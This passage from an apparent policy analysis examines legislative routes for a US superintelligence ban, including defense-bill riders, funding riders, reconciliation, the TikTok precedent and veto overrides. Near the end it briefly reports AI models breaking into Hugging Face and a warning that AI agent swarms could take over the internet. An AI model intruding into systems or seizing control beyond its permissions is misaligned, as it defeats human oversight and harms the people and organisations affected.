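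This procedure protects anything in the final text, because few members will vote against a whole defense bill over one clause on AI. But it lets a few leaders remove provisions that both chambers support. In 2025, the House and Senate each voted to make military health insurance cover fertility treatment, and the Armed Services leaders kept the provision in their compromise. Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson then took it out.

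Negotiators also left out a restriction on the AI industry that year. The Senate's version contained the GAIN AI Act, which, according to Steptoe's summary, would have required companies that export advanced AI chips to countries such as China to certify that American buyers had priority. The chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against the measure.

Democrats will lead both committees in 2027, and Johnson will no longer be speaker. But the final bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republican negotiators could refuse to support it unless any ban is removed.

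### What recent defense bills have done about AI

Congress has passed most of its AI legislation since late 2022 through the NDAA, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. Most govern the Pentagon's own AI. One bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek across the department, and another, section 1533, requires a common framework for assessing AI models. In *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, takes some credit for keeping section 1533 in the final text.

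Section 1535 is probably the closest federal law has come to dealing with superintelligence. It requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the department's second-ranking civilian and the military's second-ranking officer. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must study technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that now exist, including ways for people to override them.

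The provision shows how quickly the defense route can work. Senator Mike Rounds proposed much the same committee in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), introduced on 31 July 2025, and the provision became law 140 days later as part of the NDAA. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the NDAA defined AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", while the final act uses the term without defining it. Unlike a study, a criminal ban would need a definition.

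The steering committee has to meet only once every three months, and the act gives it no staff or budget of its own. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, four weeks into the new Congress, and the unclassified part has to be public. If senior officers warned in the report that they might lose control of advanced AI, supporters of a ban would have far better evidence to show skeptical Republicans than an open letter. But the report could just as easily recommend moving faster than China.

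A defense bill can also regulate private companies. The fiscal 2026 act includes the COINS Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors. Earlier Treasury rules already prohibit some AI investments based on computing thresholds, as Kraus explains. The fiscal 2021 act, which Congress passed over Trump's veto, required millions of private companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025, during Trump's second term, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce this rule against American companies. So a ban on superintelligence would not be out of place in an NDAA, though the administration might not enforce it.

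### The failed attempts to add preemption

The best recent test of attaching a contested AI provision to such a bill involved one that favored the industry. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Republican leaders were looking for a way to block the enforcement of state AI laws. Trump publicly urged Congress to put the measure in the annual defense bill, the NDAA. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the NDAA was not the best place for it, and the final text left it out.

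The president, the House leadership and much of the AI industry backed preemption, but it failed because the bill needed Democratic votes and some Republicans also objected. Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee later wrote that the final bill had dropped or changed many "partisan riders and poison pills". A superintelligence ban would start with much weaker backing, and in 2027 Republicans could call it a poison pill.

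Smaller requests are more likely to get into at least a draft. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation earlier in 2026.

### The fiscal 2027 bill and the next one

The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 has been unusually partisan. On 30 June 2026, the House rejected the Rules Committee's proposed terms of debate by 224 to 198. It approved a second set of terms on 21 July by 214 to 211 and passed the bill the next day by 216 to 212. In the Senate, Democrats opposed to the war with Iran and the growth in defense spending kept the bill off the floor, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). A vote on 14 July to begin debate won only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. The Senate version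 was still only a committee draft in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the House bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress had not enacted a final version by 5 December.

None of this helps a ban, because Republicans run both committees until January. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the bill's AI provisions deal mainly with autonomous weapons, procurement and adversaries' abilities. One amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have created an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon, based on the assumption that somebody will build AGI.

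The terms of debate that the House adopted on 21 July instructed the clerk to add the SAVE America Act, a voter eligibility bill, to the NDAA after it passed. Democrats on the Rules Committee tried to delete that instruction and lost by 4 votes to 8, as the House Rules Committee's *Vote No. 404* records. In 2027, a Democratic Rules Committee could add a superintelligence ban in the same way, without members having to vote on the ban by itself. The ban would then pass the House, but senators could still refuse to take up the bill or insist on removing the ban.

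Supporters of a ban should therefore aim for the fiscal 2028 NDAA, which the new committees will write in 2027. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has enacted the NDAA an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October. On that schedule, a ban would become law in mid-November 2027. Greg Casar's proposed "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement would fit the NDAA better than S. 5493, which would create a new cabinet department. The Armed Services leaders are unlikely to accept that in a defense bill.

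### Funding riders and edited embryos

Congress also has to fund the government each year, and its spending bills often include riders, provisions that forbid agencies to spend money on particular activities. One rider has effectively prevented anyone in the United States from legally starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo.

Since fiscal 2016, the law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has barred the agency from acknowledging applications for clinical research that involves heritable changes to human embryos. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, which treats an edited embryo meant for pregnancy as such a product. Because the agency cannot accept the application, the trial cannot legally begin.

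The rider's second sentence is just as important, because it treats these applications as if the FDA had never received them. A clinical trial application normally takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to spend money on reviewing these applications, a researcher might have argued that the trial could start once the 30 days had passed.

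This works as a ban only because researchers need the government's approval first. They do not need approval to edit embryos in a laboratory without starting a pregnancy. In 2017, a team at Oregon Health & Science University legally edited dozens of human embryos without federal money. Another rider, which Congress has renewed since 1996, forbids federal health agencies to fund research that destroys embryos, but scientists have continued that research with private money.

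### A rider on AI

Private AI developers are in the same position as the Oregon team, because no federal law requires them to get approval before training a model. A rider could forbid the Pentagon from buying a superintelligence or the Department of Energy from helping to build one at its national laboratories. It could also stop agencies from leasing federal land for data centers used to develop one. But a company could still develop one with its own money, land and computers.

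Losing government business would not be much of a deterrent. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For OpenAI, the full $200 million would equal about 2% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone:

$200 million ÷ $10 billion = 2%

Congress could increase the pressure by barring federal agencies from doing business with any company developing superintelligence, even for private customers. It did something similar in the NDAA for fiscal 2019, which barred agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE and from contracting with firms that used it in their own operations. A large cloud company might give up a research project to keep its federal contracts, but a start-up with no federal customers would have no such incentive.

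A rider would be far more powerful if Congress first passed a licensing law. Suppose a statute required federal approval before anyone trained a system that could improve itself. A later rider could bar the agency from accepting applications for such systems and treat any that arrived as never received. Training them would then be illegal, even though Congress had never passed a permanent ban. The same rider would have no effect under a testing law that let companies release a model whatever the result.

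Riders last only as long as the funding law that contains them, so opponents get a chance to remove them every year. In 2019, a House subcommittee left the embryo rider out of its draft, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later. Short-term funding laws, called continuing resolutions, usually keep existing riders in force but add few new ones. In fiscal 2025, the military spent a whole year under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

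Opponents of a superintelligence ban could use riders too. A future Congress could leave the ban in place but cut off the money to enforce it. Congress has done something similar with medical marijuana, which remained illegal under federal law. Since fiscal 2015, a rider has stopped the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the rider could also block prosecutions of people who had followed those state laws.

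Large funding bills sometimes also carry complete laws on other subjects. In December 2022, Congress used one to change how it counts electoral votes. A ban could pass the same way, but party leaders would have to agree to include it, just as they would for the NDAA. Funding for fiscal 2027 was still unsettled in late November, nearly two months into the fiscal year, according to Beinart (2026), in *Coons*. If Congress has passed only a short-term measure by January, the new Democratic majority will have an early chance to negotiate over riders.

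### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Reconciliation would let Democrats pass a bill without Republican votes in the Senate. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, in which they instruct committees to change taxes or spending by certain amounts. The resolution does not need the president's signature. The Senate can debate the resulting bill for only 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it. Democrats could lose five of their 56 senators and still pass the bill, though Trump could veto it.

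The Byrd rule limits what the bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. The parliamentarian advises whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it. In 2021, the parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage broke the rule, although the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years.

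A flat prohibition on superintelligence would almost certainly fail this test. It would restrict what companies may build, and any change in tax receipts would be a side effect. Adding a large fine would not help much, because the money would still be incidental to the prohibition.

A tax on large training runs has a much better chance, since raising revenue is what reconciliation is for. Congress used the procedure in 2022 to charge oil and gas companies for leaking methane, starting at $900 a ton. A similar AI tax might charge $1 for every 10<sup>17</sup> operations above a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would then cost its developer:

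(10<sup>27</sup> − 10<sup>25</sup>) ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> × $1 = $9.9 billion

That is about what OpenAI took in during the third quarter of 2026. The tax would make companies think hard about each run, but a company that expected superintelligence to earn trillions would pay it. If Congress raised the rate until nobody would pay, the tax would bring in almost nothing, and opponents could more easily argue that it was really a prohibition and didn't belong in the bill.

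Congress could probably use reconciliation to collect a fee for federal testing and give the money to the Department of Energy to hire testers. The order to submit a model for testing, and the rule against releasing one without it, would probably have to be removed because they are regulations. A 2025 dispute over gun silencers illustrates the distinction. Republicans wanted to use reconciliation to end both the $200 federal tax on silencers and the requirement to register them. The parliamentarian objected to ending registration, so they kept the requirement and cut the tax to zero.

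A drafter could try to connect testing to the tax instead, by charging a much lower rate on models that pass an independent evaluation. Congress did something similar in the 2022 climate law, which passed through reconciliation and offered most clean energy projects a tax credit five times larger if they met certain wage and apprenticeship standards. The parliamentarian might still decide that the safety condition was the provision's real purpose. Even if the provision survived, a company could choose to pay the full rate and skip the evaluation.

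Republicans will probably not pass another reconciliation bill before Democrats could start one in 2027. The House adopted a blueprint for a third Republican bill in July 2026, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. After the election, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that the bill was probably no longer an option. In a Democratic bill, an AI tax would have to compete with health care and other priorities for space, and Trump might well veto the bill. A later majority could also undo the tax with 51 Senate votes. Republicans used reconciliation in 2025 to postpone the methane charge until 2034.

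### The TikTok law

The closest precedent for attaching a technology ban to a must-pass bill is the 2024 law on TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The law barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. Members of both parties feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw.

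The bill became law 50 days after its introduction on 5 March 2024:

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | House Energy and Commerce Committee approves the bill | 50–0 |
| 13 March | House passes it as a stand-alone bill | 352–65 |
| 20 April | House passes a revised version with other national security measures | 360–58 |
| 23 April | Senate passes the version attached to foreign aid | 79–18 |
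| 24 April | President Biden signs it | |

The stand-alone TikTok bill slowed in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Commerce Committee, had doubts about it. House leaders then combined a revised version with about $95 billion in aid, mainly for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. They extended the time for a sale from about six months to nine, with a possible three more, and Cantwell supported the change. Senators who wanted to stop the TikTok provision now had to vote against the aid as well.

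TikTok sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. TikTok briefly shut down the app. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he kept renewing the order. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well under way with binding agreements in place, which Trump had not done.

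Apple and Google hesitated to restore the app because the law set a maximum penalty of $5,000 for each user. With TikTok's 170 million American users, that came to:

170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion

Apple and Google put TikTok back in their app stores in February 2025 after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them that they would not face penalties. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. In January 2026, a year after the law's deadline, ByteDance completed a deal that moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20%.

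### How a superintelligence ban compares

A superintelligence ban has some of the same advantages, since its supporters can also present it as a matter of national security and members of both parties worry about the technology. Congress acted against TikTok mostly because of what China might do later, which shows that members will sometimes restrict a company before a disaster happens.

But the TikTok bill had already won 352 votes in the House before leaders attached it to the aid package. The package overcame hesitation in the Senate, while a superintelligence ban has the much larger problem of too few votes. The TikTok law was also easier to draft because it named the company and the app, while a superintelligence ban has to describe something that does not yet exist. ByteDance could comply by selling TikTok, which would keep operating, and American competitors such as Meta stood to gain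 if TikTok left the country. A superintelligence ban would stop leading American companies from building their most ambitious product, without the option of selling it instead. Biden had also promised to sign the TikTok bill, whereas Trump wants the United States to build superintelligence first.

Even if Congress passed a ban, the president might not enforce it, as happened with the TikTok law for a year. He could sign a defense bill to get the military money and then tell prosecutors to ignore the ban inside it. To make that harder, Congress could let state attorneys general ask federal courts to halt a prohibited training run. It could also penalize the cloud companies and chip suppliers that served the project, since Apple and Google took the TikTok law seriously until Bondi reassured them. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so an executive who broke the ban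 in 2028 could still face trial under the next president. Trump could remove that risk with a pardon, and in 2025 he pardoned even a company, the owner of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

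## Getting the president's signature or overriding a veto

Trump would almost certainly veto a bill that simply banned superintelligence. Overriding the veto would require the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and 28 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override. He has been more flexible about narrower controls on AI, so he might sign a limited bill that also gave him something he wanted. Otherwise, a ban will have to wait at least until a new president takes office in January 2029.

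### The policy of AI dominance

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked an order by President Joe Biden that required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the results of their safety tests. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). This order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so.

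The result was *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centers and power plants, and American leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" when the plan came out, according to the White House (2025).

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) treats regulation mainly as an obstacle. It directs agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden. It also calls for agencies that fund AI projects to consider giving less to states with burdensome AI rules, although under the plan, states may still pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

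The plan is more substantial on safety than its reputation suggests. It concedes that engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and it proposes a research program on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The reason it gives is that the military cannot easily use systems it cannot predict. The plan also assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The listed risks do not include loss of human control, the danger that most worries supporters of a ban. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, described the plan as more oversight combined with "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations".

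Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would. Their draft had to leave alone state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, and states' own use of AI. Trump wanted the national standard to be "minimally burdensome", which no version of a superintelligence ban would be. But he also wants preemption, which only Congress can give him in full.

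### What changed in 2026

Trump accepted a limited form of federal oversight on 2 June 2026, when he signed an order that lets officials check the most advanced AI models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days for the checks, according to Tech Policy Press. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. In the opening of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump still credited America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation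 with overly burdensome regulation".

Ten days later, the administration took a much stricter step when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so Congress could not easily tell what would get a model blocked.

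Trump sees no contradiction between blocking models and opposing regulation. On 14 September, he responded to calls for oversight from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk by calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that he also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Trump is evidently willing to stop a company himself, but a statute would let Congress decide when a company had to stop and would bind him too.

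Eight days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call. On 29 September he and the leaders of AI companies signed the accord on self-policing, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Trump had ordered agencies a few days earlier to use the term superintelligence for all AI, so the task force's name is not a sign of alarm about superintelligence.

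Trump's tone softened in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

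In less than two years, the administration went from repealing AI rules to vetting models before release, and it took two models off the market. Trump also went from dismissing the danger to saying it needed to be managed. But his position on binding legislation did not change, and he still judged every proposal by its effect on the race with China. He might therefore sign a testing law, but he is very unlikely to sign a ban.

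### The China objection

People who hold the dominance view argue that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive economic and military advantage. The United States is ahead, "by a lot" in Trump's estimate. On this view, an American ban would stop only American laboratories. China would eventually overtake them and build superintelligence under the control of the Chinese Communist Party, and the United States would have given up its best means of defending itself.

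This objection is strong against a permanent ban that the United States adopts alone, but weaker against a short pause. If China were nine months behind, American companies could stop for six months and still be ahead, whereas a permanent ban would eventually eliminate any lead.

Supporters of a ban reply that the argument assumes the winner of the race could control the superintelligence it built. If nobody could, they say, an American victory would be as disastrous as a Chinese one, and racing would only bring the disaster sooner. Even if they are right, a US ban alone would not protect Americans, because they would still need China to stop.

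The administration has not always put the race first. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue. Democrats could fairly ask why he allowed these sales if losing the race would be so dangerous. The Action Plan notes that America and its allies hold near-monopolies on many critical parts of the chip supply chain, which suggests that tighter export controls could slow China during an American pause. They would not stop China permanently, though, because it is building its own chip industry.

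Some industry leaders also deny that competition excuses everything. Boak quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But Altman was backing a slower pace of development and wanted Washington to help with international coordination, so his statement is better support for an agreement with China than for a ban without one.

#### Making the ban conditional

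Congress could meet the objection by making an American ban depend on what other countries do. It did this for nuclear testing in a 1992 law, which stopped American tests for nine months, allowed a limited number until September 1996, and prohibited them after that unless another country carried out a test. The law took effect without any agreement from other countries. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which ended the statutory ban. By then President Bill Clinton had signed an international test ban treaty, and the United States did not resume testing.

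A similar clause could lift a ban on superintelligence if China tried to build it. But the nuclear clause worked because instruments around the world can detect an underground explosion, while a forbidden training run may look like any other data center work from outside. The Action Plan recommends exploring location verification for advanced chips, to keep them out of hostile countries. The same technology might help inspectors check compliance with an agreement, though it would not cover chips made by China. The statute would also have to specify who decides whether China has broken the terms. If it left this to the president, Trump could end the ban by announcing that China was trying to build superintelligence.

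The alternative is a ban that takes effect only after China agrees to one. This would answer the objection completely, but Trump could keep the ban from taking effect by not negotiating.

#### Negotiating after a ban

Sanders and Casar would instead stop American development first and require the government to seek agreements afterward. An unwilling president could satisfy that duty with a few fruitless meetings. The United States might also have less to offer in the talks, because China would already have the American restraint it wanted. The sponsors could answer that stopping first would prove American sincerity and remove one of Beijing's reasons to race. Whether that would work depends on whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI more than falling behind, and nobody in Congress can be sure that they do.

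Casar's point about voluntary commitments is a good answer to companies that want to police themselves. It does not answer a senator who wants an agreement with China first, because a country does not give its rivals power over it by regulating medicines more strictly than they do.

Seventeen senators, including Maria Cantwell, took a more cautious approach in a letter to Trump on 23 September 2026, the day before his planned summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, they asked for talks on standards for developing and testing AI, human control of autonomous systems, and technology to verify that both sides complied. Their interest in verification matters because it is the hardest part of any agreement. But the senators wanted to protect American "leadership in AI" as well as set guardrails, and they did not ask for a prohibition. The letter also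 does not oblige the president to act.

### Counting to two thirds

Once Congress sends the president a bill, he has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or return it with his objections. If he does neither, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents him from returning it. In that case the bill dies, which is called a pocket veto. For example, if Trump received a bill on Monday 1 March 2027 and Congress stayed in session, he would have until the end of Friday 12 March.

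A vetoed bill goes back to the chamber where it started. If two thirds of the members voting there want to override, the other chamber votes as well. With every member voting, this takes 67 senators and 290 representatives:

Senate: 67 − 56 Democrats = 11 Republicans

House: 290 − 260 Democrats = 30 Republicans, or 28 if Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs

That is a quarter of Senate Republicans but only about a sixth of House Republicans. Sponsors who expect a veto should therefore start the bill in the House, since a successful vote there would put pressure on the Senate. A bill that started in the Senate could die there before the House voted.

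Each Democrat who opposes the bill raises the number of Republicans needed by one. In the earlier illustration of Senate support, the testing law would fall 7 votes short of overriding a veto, the pause 18 short and the full ban 38 short.

Absences lower the threshold slightly. If 16 Republican senators stayed away, the 56 Democrats would make up exactly two thirds of the 84 voting. A few Republicans might skip the vote to avoid opposing either Trump or their constituents, but 16 absences would look like a rebellion against Trump.

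The response to Trump's first two vetoes of his second term, in December 2025, suggests that Republicans tend to yield to pressure from him. One bill would have eased the repayment terms for a water pipeline in Colorado, and the other would have expanded land reserved for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida. Both had passed without a recorded vote in either chamber, but on 8 January 2026 most House Republicans voted to sustain the vetoes.

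About 35 Republicans voted to override the pipeline veto, roughly one in six of the Republicans who voted. The same proportion of Republicans in the new House would be about 29, almost exactly the number Democrats will need. But the pipeline bill helped a Republican colleague, Lauren Boebert, and no wealthy industry opposed it. A superintelligence ban would probably attract far fewer Republicans, especially since many Republicans in competitive districts have just lost their seats.

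### Russia sanctions and the 2021 defense bill

Congress has twice shown that it can impose a law on Trump when both parties agree. In July 2017, it passed new sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill also gave Congress time to review and block any attempt by Trump to lift the Russian sanctions, which he objected to as an intrusion on his control of foreign policy. But 98 senators had voted for the bill, so a veto would have been pointless. He signed it on 2 August, calling it "seriously flawed".

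The signature did not guarantee enforcement. The act required sanctions on anyone who did significant business with Russia's defense or intelligence sectors. In January 2018, the State Department announced that it did not yet need to impose any because the threat alone was deterring deals. Turkey received Russian air defense missiles in July 2019, but Trump did not sanction it under the act until December 2020, just after Congress passed a defense bill ordering him to do so.

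That defense bill was the only one Congress enacted over Trump's veto in his first term. He rejected it on 23 December 2020 because it would rename military bases that honored Confederate officers and did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The House overrode him five days later with the votes of 109 Republicans, and the Senate followed on New Year's Day. *The new battle for Congress* (Lotz, 2026) cites this override as evidence that members can still unite against Trump across party lines.

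| Measure | House vote | Senate vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia sanctions, passage, July 2017 | 419–3 | 98–2 | Trump signed |
| Defense bill, override, December 2020 and January 2021 | 322–87 | 81–13 | Became law over the veto |
| Colorado pipeline, override, January 2026 | 248–177 | None | Veto stood |
| Miccosukee land, override, January 2026 | 236–188 | None | Veto stood |

Neither success is easy to repeat with a ban. The defense bill had passed with 335 votes in the House and 84 in the Senate before the veto, and included pay and benefits for the armed forces. Trump had also lost the 2020 election and had less than three weeks left in office when the Senate overrode him. In 2027 he will still have almost two years to punish disloyal Republicans. The sanctions bill punished foreign governments, whereas a superintelligence ban would restrict some of America's most valuable companies.

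The 2021 vote also suggests that putting a ban in a defense bill could lose the votes of senators who might otherwise support it. The 13 senators who voted to sustain the veto included Republicans Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, who have since sponsored AI safety bills. They also included the progressives Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley, several of whom regularly oppose large military budgets. If Trump vetoed a defense bill that contained a superintelligence ban, Sanders might have to choose between voting for the military budget and helping to defeat his own proposal.

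### What might persuade Trump to sign

Trump has publicized his plans to use the veto. On election night he posted a picture of a red hat with "VETO" on it, and he later told Fox News that Democrats were "really not in control". By 27 November he was calling himself "Veto Corleone", after the mafia family in *The Godfather*. But Reed (2026) reports in *Trump dubs himself ‘Veto Corleone’ as Democrats prepare to take power* that he also signaled a willingness to work with Democrats. Giella suggests that he may have to reconsider his threats on AI, because AI is one of the few subjects on which both parties want action.

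The most obvious offer to Trump is preemption of state AI laws. Democrats could combine a single national standard with a narrow ban on AI that designs its own successors. Trump could then claim to have eliminated the "50 discordant" state regimes he complained about in the December 2025 order. But some Democrats would refuse to give up state laws, and Trump might not think the trade necessary while his Justice Department can challenge those laws in court. The offer would almost certainly be too small to secure a full ban.

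Congress could instead attach the ban to something Trump wants more than he wants to block it. President George H. W. Bush strongly objected to the 1992 limits on nuclear testing, but he signed them a month before the presidential election because they were in a spending bill that also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant physics project in Texas. Trump might accept a narrow ban in return for military spending or some project of his own. That would probably work best if the ban took up a few pages of a very long bill and he could talk about the rest.

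An agreement with China might change Trump's position more than any domestic bargain, because it would remove his main objection. If the deal froze both countries' most dangerous projects while America was ahead, he could present it as a victory in the race. A formal treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the senators present, much the same majority as an override, but the president would be asking Republicans for their votes instead of threatening them. He could also make an agreement without a treaty and ask Congress to carry it out through an ordinary law, which would need only 60 senators to end debate. Nothing he has said in public suggests that he is seeking such a ban, and his UN speech suggests the opposite.

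An accident could also change Trump's mind, though the events of 2026 suggest it would have to be very serious. He called the danger a hoax two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In November, after outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, Clayton said officials had found no cyberattack, and Vice President JD Vance said, "We don't see a crisis coming down." Even after a disaster that AI had clearly caused, Trump might prefer to use export controls to shut down the model responsible, as he did with Anthropic's, and keep the power for himself.

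Trump could also let a popular bill become law without signing it. Jonathan Lewallen, a political scientist at the University of Tampa who studies veto threats, told Lotz that such threats may lose their force over the next two years, and that the administration might then quietly let some bills it dislikes take effect. This would spare Trump the defeat of an override and the embarrassment of endorsing a law he had attacked. He might plausibly do this with a testing law that passed by a wide margin, but a superintelligence ban is a much less likely candidate because he has promised to win the AI race.

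Even if Trump signed a ban reluctantly, or it became law without his signature, he would still be in charge of enforcing it. He delayed the sanctions on Turkey for more than a year and did not enforce the TikTok law, so supporters should be wary of weakening a ban's enforcement provisions just to get it signed.

### Waiting for January 2029

Democrats may find a veto useful even if they cannot override it. Warren responded to Trump's hat by proposing to "test that out" with popular bills. As Lotz notes, vetoes of such bills would give Democrats material for the 2028 campaign, and if they won the presidency and kept Congress, they could pass the same bills again.

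Democrats expanded children's health insurance by trying again under a new president after two vetoes. In 2007, a new Democratic Congress passed an expansion of the program, and President George W. Bush vetoed it. The House voted 273 to 156 to override, 13 votes short. Bush then vetoed a second version. Democrats passed another expansion in January 2009, and President Barack Obama signed it on 4 February, 15 days after he took office. But children's health insurance was far more familiar to voters than superintelligence, and many Republicans had supported the bill from the start. A vetoed superintelligence ban could even hurt Democrats if Republicans persuaded voters that it would have helped China.

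Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, but the next Congress begins on 3 January. If that Congress passed a ban in its first days, its leaders could wait until after the inauguration to send the bill to the White House, because the ten-day period begins only when the president receives it. A bill passed in the final days of 2028 would be at greater risk, since Trump could pocket veto it.

With a president who supported the ban, a united Democratic caucus of the current size would need 4 Republican senators instead of 11, or none if it had abolished the filibuster. The new president might also persuade some Democratic senators who have so far avoided taking a position. But voters will also elect a third of the Senate and the whole House in 2028, and Democrats could easily lose seats after gaining so many in 2026.

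A Democratic president would not necessarily want a ban either. Fortune reported that several potential candidates were rushing out AI proposals in September 2026. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Both are forms of regulation rather than bans. A Republican successor might continue the policy of dominance.

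The main drawback of waiting for the next president is that AI could become dangerous before then. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If so, the danger would arrive by September 2027, 16 months before Trump leaves office. Supporters of a ban therefore have a strong reason to accept a weaker law in the meantime, provided it doesn't settle the question permanently. For instance, Democrats could write a testing law that expires in mid-2029, so that the next president and Congress would have to take up AI again within months of taking office.
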